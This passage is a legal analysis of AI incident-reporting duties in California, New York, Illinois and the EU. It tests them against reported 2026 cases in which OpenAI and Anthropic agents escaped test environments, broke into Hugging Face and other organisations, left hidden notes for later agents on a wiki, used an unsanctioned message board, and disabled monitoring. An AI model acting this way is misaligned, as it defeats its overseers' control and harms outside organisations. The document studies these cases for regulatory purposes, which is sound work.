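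A developer may work to the shortest deadline. A paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center predicts that many frontier companies will comply with the strictest common standard. One report by 7 March would meet all three deadlines in the example. A developer could also send New York and Illinois a brief report in the first week and California a fuller one three weeks later, which would leave the states with different accounts of one event. All three laws allow a developer to amend a report when it learns more, but none requires amendments.

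The annual statistics have a similar weakness. Each state must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. An incident that meets the shared definition should produce a report in each state, so anyone who adds up the three published totals would count it three times, and the mistake may not be visible in the anonymised data. A shared reference number for each incident would prevent this, but none of the laws provides for one.

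### How New York came to use California's text

New York's legislature passed its own bill in 2025, and its main terms differed from California's. According to a July summary by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025), a frontier model had to have taken both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. A distilled model also counted if its teacher was a frontier model and its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), a developer was "large" if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Developers had to report "safety incidents", which included known cases of critical harm and some events that had not yet caused any.

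Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would then amend it, through what New York governors call a chapter amendment. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes how she has used chapter amendments to sign bills with agreed changes instead of vetoing them. The signed version, as shown in New York State Senate records, still had the cost tests and the distillation clause. The amending bill, introduced on 8 January 2026, became law on 27 March, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026). It repealed and replaced the whole article and set the start date at 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the result as largely California's text with several provisions of the original bill preserved.

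The change moved some models and companies across the line in each direction:

| Example | Signed version, December 2025 | Amended version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for $80 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Distilled copy of a frontier model, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP for $6 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Developer that has spent $1 billion training frontier models and has $50 million in revenue | Large developer | Frontier developer, but not a large one |

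The cost test would have covered fewer models as computing got cheaper, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would eventually cost less than $100 million. Dropping it made the law simpler and, over time, broader. New York also dropped the distillation clause to match California, which made the law narrower. That clause addressed a real weakness of compute thresholds, because a distilled model can inherit much of its teacher's ability with far less training compute. None of the three states now explicitly counts the teacher's compute towards the student's total. With a register of deviations, New York could have kept the clause as a numbered exception and shared the rest.

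Politics also favoured California's version. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed to win enough support, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that California and New York now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

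New York's act also differs from California's in scope. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's colleges and universities when they do academic research. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California set no such geographical limit and meant its law to reach beyond the state. If California's text were the base, New York's list of deviations for incident reports would include the shorter deadline, the different starting point, the geographical limit and the university exemption. The list would not need to include the new recipient.

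### The example model under the counting clause

The clause that all three states share covers the pre-training and reinforcement learning in the worked example from the European rules. It does not mention private synthetic data, for which the developer in the example used another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The total is 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP without synthetic data and 1.07 × 10^26 with it, so the three laws apply to the model only if synthetic data is counted. The developer would then have to file incident reports, publish a transparency report before release and, if the developer is large enough, have a safety framework.

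There are reasonable arguments for both readings, but the narrow one, which excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, seems more natural. Developers generate the data before the training run, usually with a different model, so this compute is not part of the "original training run" or a modification of an earlier model. A legislature that wanted to count something as large as synthetic data could also have named it. The argument for the broader reading is that the total "shall include" the listed items, and lawyers often read "include" as introducing examples and not a complete list. The main definition also covers any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and the developer generated the data only to train this model. A developer with 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore could not be sure that the narrow reading is correct.

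The compute estimate is also uncertain. The European Commission accepts a 30 percent margin of error, but the state laws have no equivalent. If the true figure were 30 percent above the developer's narrow total, it would be 1.07 × 10^26, which is over the threshold even without counting synthetic data.

The three states could interpret identical wording differently, because each state's attorney general enforces that state's law, and courts in one state aren't bound by how courts in another read the same sentence. An official interpretation that all three adopted would settle the meaning much more cheaply than three lawsuits.

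The definitions are also ambiguous for companies that build on somebody else's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it freely, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The clause counts both runs, so the resulting model, at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, is a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. If that wording covers only the compute each company used itself, neither company is a frontier developer and nobody has to report an incident involving the model. If the original run counts towards the second company's total, that company has to report. Illinois dropped the phrase about intended use, but its definition doesn't clearly resolve the point either. The second company's status is clear under the European one-third rule.

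### The yearly review of definitions

California has a partial procedure for changing its base definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

SB 53 also requires the Department to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and to align with a federal definition as far as the purposes of the law allow. The Department must take advice from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It should prefer definitions that are simple to use, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. The counting clause meets these criteria poorly, at least for synthetic data. Because the clause is part of the definition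 of "frontier model", the Department could recommend a sentence that settles how it treats synthetic data.

The Department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to pass. The review also doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident or the reporting deadline. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) described the review more broadly when he signed the bill, as a yearly recommendation of appropriate updates to the law, but the enacted text names only those three definitions.

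The reviews in New York and Illinois are broader than California's. Their annual reports must include any recommended updates to the act, so they could propose changes to the incident definition. Neither state has California's list of criteria or its instruction to align with federal definitions. No state has to consult the others before recommending a change, although if one amended its threshold or incident definition, the three would no longer match.

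### Accepting a federal rule in place of the state's

Each state can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may do this by adopting a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must have reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that opts for the federal text and fails to follow it has broken California law, even if the text is only guidance. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal text stops meeting the conditions.

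New York copied this arrangement but also requires developers who follow a federal rule to send the state a copy of each incident report when they send it to the federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so its Office could miss incidents that it would otherwise have counted in its annual report.

The Illinois agency "shall" publish a list of qualifying federal texts, while California and New York "may" adopt regulations. To qualify in Illinois, a federal text must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, equivalent to the state's own. A qualifying text can replace the whole Illinois act, not only the reporting duty. No such federal law is in force, so the agency appears to have a duty that it can't yet carry out. A draft federal bill closely tracks the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier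 AI Goes Federal*.

The phrase "substantially equivalent" will be hard to apply because the states start from different deadlines. If Congress adopted the shared incident definition with a seven-day deadline, California could accept it as stricter than its own 15 days. New York and Illinois have 72-hour deadlines, so officials there would have to decide whether four extra days still counted as equivalent. An agency would have to compare the two rules clause by clause. That comparison would almost be a register of deviations, but none of the statutes requires an agency to publish it.

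The clauses also work only between a state and the federal government. California can't accept a report filed in New York, even though the two states define incidents identically. New York allows somewhat more sharing, since its office may choose to send incident reports to "other governmental entities", which could include another state. Illinois names its own legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies as recipients.

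### Proposals to change California's rules

Outside advice on SB 53 came before the Department of Technology's first review was due. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 paper by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, concluded that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also calls on the state to respond to the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI fully automates AI research and may then improve very quickly.

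Their report, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has no legal force. It is advice from a group of researchers to the people who put SB 53 into practice. It may still have some influence, since one of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another has since joined Anthropic, and one of the group's advisers has joined OpenAI, both of which develop frontier models.

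The state could act on part of this advice without new legislation. The Office's reporting form must include the four items in the statute, but the text doesn't appear to prevent the Office from asking for more, such as the name of the model or the harm that nearly occurred. The Legislature would have to act to shorten the deadline or to make developers report events outside the four kinds of incident. It would also have to act to make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate their own research, because SB 53 doesn't require them to disclose compute of any kind.

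Cutting California's deadline to 72 hours would remove the most visible difference among the California, New York and Illinois laws, but cutting it to 48 hours would create a new mismatch. A wider definition of an incident would give California more information, but unless the other two states adopted it too, the three would no longer share one definition.

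## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

The European Union requires reports on a wider range of harms than California, New York and Illinois do. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident", and two reporting duties use that definition. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems report to national authorities. Only the Article 55 duty has much effect now, because the Union has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

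### The four kinds of harm

A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms, according to DLA Piper (2025):

- (a) a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, if it is both serious and irreversible
- (c) a breach of the duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights
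- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, an incident that leads to a single death is serious, whatever the AI system was doing. Disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, which, read literally, would exclude a region-wide power cut that engineers repaired in six hours. Harm to fundamental rights doesn't have to meet either condition, so a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects a few applicants could cause a serious incident even if nobody suffers physical or financial damage. Property damage must be serious, but the Act sets no minimum amount.

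DLA Piper reports that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a French academic paper, identified judging seriousness uniformly as a key difficulty, particularly for high-risk systems. Authorities in 27 countries will have to make that judgement under Article 73.

### National authorities and the AI Office

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the more detailed of the two duties. A provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. In any event it has no more than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, and less time for some harms. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it can't alter the system in a way that might affect the search for causes until it has told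 the authorities. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

The 15-day limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and Article 73 doesn't explain when its knowledge counts. If the deployer's knowledge counts, an employer that waits nine days to tell the provider about unlawful rejections leaves the provider six days to report.

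Where other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties, and for medical devices, providers use Article 73 to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. They report other harms, including deaths and injuries, under the existing rules for the sector. A European total of AI incidents would therefore have to include reports from several regimes as well as those made under Article 73.

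The 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* also make the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions for some sectors. Providers of high-risk systems in this class must report serious incidents directly to the Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. One company could therefore have to send the Office two reports on the same accident, one as the provider of the model and one as the provider of the system.

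Article 55 requires a model provider to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". It sets no deadline in days and doesn't list what a report must contain. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before a provider must report it.

### Deadlines and contents in the Code of Practice

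Independent experts wrote a voluntary code to help model providers comply with the Act. Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplies the deadlines that Article 55 lacks. They largely match those in Article 73:

| Harm | Code of Practice, for models | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
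| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

The Code counts its deadline from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, while Article 73 counts from awareness of the incident. Suppose a company reads about a death on 1 March and first suspects on 20 March that its AI contributed. Under the Code, the report is due on 30 March. Under Article 73, it would be due on 11 March if knowing about the death were enough. The company could argue that a death becomes a "serious incident" only once an AI system has played a part in it, so its awareness began on 20 March. The Commission could settle this with one sentence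 of guidance.

The first report must give the incident's dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. California's form, by comparison, has four items. The Code then requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The final report must also analyze the root cause and any related patterns, such as near misses. An incident is resolved when the company has taken corrective measures, so a company that is slow to take them can also file its final report later.

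Companies may cover several similar incidents in a single report if they all happen within the reporting period for the first one. This saves paperwork, but a regulator who counts reports will undercount incidents.

The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches has a weaker legal basis than its other deadlines. A cybersecurity breach isn't one of the four harms in Article 3(49), and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own wording. If thieves copied a model's parameters from storage and did nothing with them, no AI system would have malfunctioned, and it's doubtful that any listed harm would have occurred. The Act may therefore not require a report of such a theft, even though the Code sets a deadline for one. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions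 the Code leaves unanswered.

### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident commitment. Meta refused to sign, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), and the Chinese developer DeepSeek isn't on the list.

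Companies whose models carry systemic risk must report serious incidents even if they haven't signed the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that non-signatories must show by other adequate means that they comply, such as an analysis of the gaps between their own measures and the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. They must report "without undue delay" but have no fixed deadline. A non-signatory that took 30 days to report a death, three times as long as the Code allows, would probably have to explain the delay. Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time.

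The Commission can now fine providers, and it may learn of a missed report from a provider's customers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build on someone else's model can file complaints, including about incident reporting.

### Incidents inside a laboratory

The definition of a serious incident refers to AI *systems*, but Article 55 puts the reporting duty on providers of AI *models*. Under the Act's recitals, a model is a component that becomes a system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Lawyers began to argue about the mismatch after July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

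Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that incident was reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report even this one. The answer depends on whether an AI system was involved, whether the Act covers a model that isn't on the market, and whether one of the four harms occurred.

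The difference between a model and a system is probably the easiest part to resolve. If a model could never be involved in a serious incident, Article 55's reporting duty would never apply, and courts usually avoid readings that leave a provision with no effect. The Code's test, sensibly, is whether a company's model was involved in an incident. Models that escape from tests are also usually agents, which developers have connected to tools and allowed to act with some independence. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs. An agent under test seems to fit that definition, whether or not anyone sells it.

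The market condition is harder to overcome. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows that the amended Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market. A company might test two models, one that it already sells in Europe and one that it has not released. If both escape and do the same damage, the company is clearly the provider of the model it sells, but it can argue that nobody is yet the provider of the unreleased one.

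There are good arguments against that conclusion. Developers must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk before they finish training it, so some duties begin before release. The Code also covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". But the Code is voluntary and can't widen the Act's scope. A company that had an accident with an unreleased model would have a serious argument that it owed no report. That would be a problem because the newest models are often the most capable. Article 73 wouldn't fill the gap, because it covers only high-risk systems on the Union market and sends reports to the country where the incident happened.

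An escape must also lead to one of the four harms to be reportable. If a model got into another company's computers and engineers removed it before it did any damage, the developer might have nothing to report. Under the Code, this would be a near miss, and near misses appear in reports only as background to a separate, serious incident.

The Commission has acted as though at least some of its powers cover laboratory incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office requested information from both companies about models that had broken into outside organisations, after it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The same report says legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary tool that the Office uses before formal proceedings, so they don't establish that either company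 had a duty to report. A shared base definition could avoid this dispute by covering any AI model or system, released or not.

### Late guidance and postponed duties

The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The Commission's later proposal to amend the Act still listed the guidance as in preparation. No final version is known as of December 2026.

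The examples in the draft suggest that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. The Commission also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, which may encourage companies to report doubtful cases. The draft (European Commission, 2025) excludes reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk, but its interpretation of the four harms might still influence the reporting duty in Article 55, since both duties use the same definition.

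The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, puts the delay at 16 months for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 12 months for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those dates. Until then, the duty to report AI incidents that works in practice in Europe has no deadline in the law and no guidance from the Commission.

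### One portal for incident reports

The Commission has proposed a single website for reporting cybersecurity incidents under several EU laws. ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, would run the site, according to Alston & Bird. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package that is separate from the AI amendments already in force.

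Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and Incident Reporting* lists six sets of rules that the portal would serve, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and financial firms' computer systems. The AI Act isn't among them. If an AI agent broke into a bank, the bank could report the breach through the portal, but the agent's developer would have to report separately to the AI Office.

DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry body, asked lawmakers in February to add the AI Act to the European Union's proposed single portal for incident reports. It also asked for one template, a common starting point and a deadline of about 72 hours for a substantive report. These further requests matter more for a common baseline than the portal does, because companies could send all their reports through one website and still have to follow six incompatible definitions. In March, six governments,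 including France and Germany, circulated a joint paper on the portal, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (Council of the European Union, 2026). The portal was still a proposal then, and no adopted version is known.

### The European and Californian lists

Two of California's four kinds of reportable event count only if someone dies or is injured. The third, harm from a catastrophic risk, can be property damage alone, and the fourth, deception of the developer, requires no harm.

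| Harm or event | European "serious incident" | Californian "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Any death, or serious harm to health | Only from loss of control, tampering with or theft of parameters, or a catastrophic risk that comes true |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Not listed separately |
| Fundamental rights | Yes | No |
| Property | Serious harm, no set amount | Only from a catastrophic risk, probably above $1 billion |
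| Environment | Serious harm | Not listed separately |
| Model deceives its developer but harms nobody | No | Yes, if it materially increases catastrophic risk |

The European and Californian lists each include incidents that the other leaves out. If a user died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, the chatbot's provider might have to report the death in Europe, but probably not in California unless the developer had lost control of the model. If a model secretly switched off its monitoring software and hurt nobody, California might require a report, but Europe would not.

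If the European definition were the baseline, California would need one deviation to leave out fundamental rights, another to add deception, and others to narrow the remaining harms. New York and Illinois could list the same deviations.

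## The 2026 AI agent incidents under several reporting rules

Between April and July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers or used websites in ways their developers had not intended. Five of these incidents became public between July and September. They were the first serious test of the reporting rules in California and Europe, and none clearly required a report under either. The result would have been much the same under New York's rule, which takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic still told the European Commission about two of the incidents before the public knew. Two others became public because outside researchers published their findings.

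### What happened and what harm followed

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing, one of them unreleased, escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Nobody was hurt. The agents compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes the effect on customers' material as limited.

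Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

DseWiki is a German wiki written by software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results and leave links, answers and hints for later agents. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Some agents also tested ways around their own restrictions and probed the site for security flaws. The known harm is mostly clutter and the work of removing it.

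RubyGems is an online registry where programmers share software. Outside researchers say that OpenAI agents targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. Euractiv reported that OpenAI said the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. The company said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything. Nobody has established any harm.

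In the last incident, Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script*, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, which is presumably the same episode. Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. A statistics portal seems less likely to hold patients' records than a claims system, although "non-public" could describe data in either.

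### When each government found out

| Incident | When it happened | Developer's discovery | Private notice to a government | Formal report | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | European Commission, by 21 July | To the AI Office, date unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | European Commission, before 30 July | None confirmed | 30 July |
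| DseWiki | 11 May–2 July | Unknown | Unknown | Sources conflict | By 7 September |
| RubyGems | May | Unknown | Unknown | None by 18 September | 11 September, by outside researchers |
| Medicare portal | June | About a month before the notice | Australian government, by email, date unknown | None known | By 23 September |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If that is accurate, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of reaching its conclusion.

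The first two dates are uncertain. Stegmüller dates the start of the attack to 9 July, two days earlier than OpenAI does. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reports security experts' finding that OpenAI staff noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, similarly alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escapes before the attack. If those signs count as discovery, OpenAI discovered the problem two months before the attack. Regulators would also have to decide whether the escapes in May and the attack in July were one incident or several.

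It isn't clear whether OpenAI reported DseWiki. ABC Color's 7 September story about the site quoted Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, who confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported DseWiki to the AI Office. Regnier may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, or Euractiv, which linked to its own earlier article, may have repeated something that was no longer true. A published list of report numbers, each with a one-line subject, would have shown whether OpenAI had reported DseWiki without revealing anything confidential.

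A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv wrote that the Hugging Face incident seemed to be the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, and suggested that the company might be reading the European reporting duty narrowly.

OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach to notify the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory, and that Google disclosed this nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked for comment.

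The table separates private notices from formal reports because governments can use them differently. A provider that files a formal report accepts, at least for the moment, that the reporting duty might apply. The Commission has published a template for such reports, according to act legal. A private briefing may leave no record that anyone can count. Even the Hugging Face notice is hard to classify. Euractiv treats it as a report under the AI Act, while Euronews described the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office as voluntary, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A common baseline would need to record a report's status as well as its date.

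### California's threshold

In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported California's position that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's text supports that conclusion for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The agents did not steal or alter a model's parameters in a way that led to injury. OpenAI lost control of its models, but loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was far below the scale that the definition of catastrophic risk requires.

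Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to defeat controls, could realistically cover an incident like this, because it requires no injury or damage. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Using a hidden channel might count as deception, though an agent can break a rule without trying to mislead anyone. The law also requires that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably have decided either way on whether it did, and the state's finding suggests that officials thought it did not.

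An episode outside the five fits the clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Disabling monitoring is close to what the clause describes, and the exception for tests meant to provoke deception probably wouldn't apply because the agents were in ordinary internal use. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the risk had materially increased. If it did file a report, the public may not know yet, since California's first annual summary isn't due until January 2027.

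The other four incidents are easier to classify:

| Incident | California, and New York from 2027 | What decides it | European Union | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, on the state's finding | No injury, and no harm on a catastrophic scale | Arguable | Whether the harm to property was serious |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | No | Same | Arguable | Same, plus whether the internal model counts |
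| DseWiki | Probably not | Whether the notes deceived OpenAI and raised catastrophic risk | Probably not | Harm to the site was minor |
| RubyGems | No | No established harm | No | No established harm |
| Medicare portal | No | No injury | Probably not | Reading non-public data is not itself a listed harm |

The DseWiki incident comes closest to meeting the deception clause, because some agents tried to get around their own restrictions and left notes where their developer might not look. The Anthropic incident fits the clause less well, because the models may not have deceived anyone if they simply attacked whatever a badly configured test allowed them to reach.

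Fischer and Presta reach the same general conclusion, that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. They also note that no federal statute clearly requires companies to report breakouts, and that the main computer-crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an agent acted by itself.

These results also assume that the models were above the 10^26 threshold, which is likely but which an outsider can't confirm.

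### The same incidents under New York's rule

New York uses the same definition as California, so the answers would have been the same there. It is more useful to compare how the deadlines would have applied if the incidents had qualified.

OpenAI had a reasonable belief by 20 July that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it could have met both deadlines. If regulators instead counted from the signs in May, OpenAI would have missed both before the attack began. The Medicare notice took a month, so it would have missed the New York and California deadlines, as well as the five days that the European Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach.

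Outside researchers published their account of the RubyGems incident on 11 September. If that gave OpenAI a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had happened, New York's deadline would have been 14 September. But OpenAI said it could not confirm the central claim. A company in that position could argue that no deadline had started because it had neither made a determination nor formed a reasonable belief. New York's wording doesn't specify how thoroughly the company must investigate. A baseline could close this gap by starting the deadline when a credible outsider notifies the developer, and by allowing the first report to state that the facts are unconfirmed.

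New York's act covers OpenAI's public models because New Yorkers use them, but its geographical limit might exclude an unreleased model that OpenAI built and tested entirely in other states. A break-in by that model could then be reportable under California law but fall outside New York's act.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable in Europe?

Bastians and Herbosch argue in *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and security, that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents like it may not be. The Act sets two main obstacles, the harm and the market condition, and small changes to the facts show how much depends on each:

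| Version of the attack | Duty to report in the EU |
|---|---|
| As it happened, with one released and one unreleased model | Arguable |
| Same attack, but only by an unreleased model | More doubtful, because OpenAI might not be that model's "provider" |
| Agents escape, but OpenAI stops them before they affect anyone | Probably none, because no listed harm occurred |
| Agents take personal data belonging to European users | Stronger, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right |

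The first claim, that this attack was reportable, can be challenged on whether the harm was serious enough. Fischer and Presta, who link to the same article, write that the Act's definition arguably does not cover the attack, since nobody was killed or hurt, critical infrastructure kept running, no fundamental rights were infringed, and no property was seriously harmed. The best counter-argument is that breaking into a company's servers and compromising part of its infrastructure is serious harm to property even if customers lost little. The Act sets no minimum amount of damage, so a court could accept this, but the limited effect that Stegmüller describes makes it harder to call the harm serious.

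Fischer and Presta report that the Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines aren't binding, but they may be enough in practice for now, because the Commission alone enforces these rules and a developer would have to go to court to overturn its reading. OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office doesn't settle the legal question either, since a cautious company may report an incident even if it doubts that it has to.

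The warning about future incidents seems stronger because of the market condition. Huxiu's commentary adds that the Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was already public, but if the unreleased model did all the damage, OpenAI could argue that even this attack fell outside the Act. Because the attack involved two models and hundreds of agents, OpenAI's own records would probably be the only evidence of which model did what.

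Others think the Act reaches further. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) argues that companies can't assume the Act exempts models they never release to the public. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Her view indicates how the Commission is likely to act, but a court would start with the Act's definitions.

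Under the same Act, Anthropic might have to report some of its three breaches and not others, even though all three come from a single set of tests. Its released models meet the market condition, but the objection that applies to OpenAI's unreleased model would also apply to any breach by Anthropic's internal model alone.

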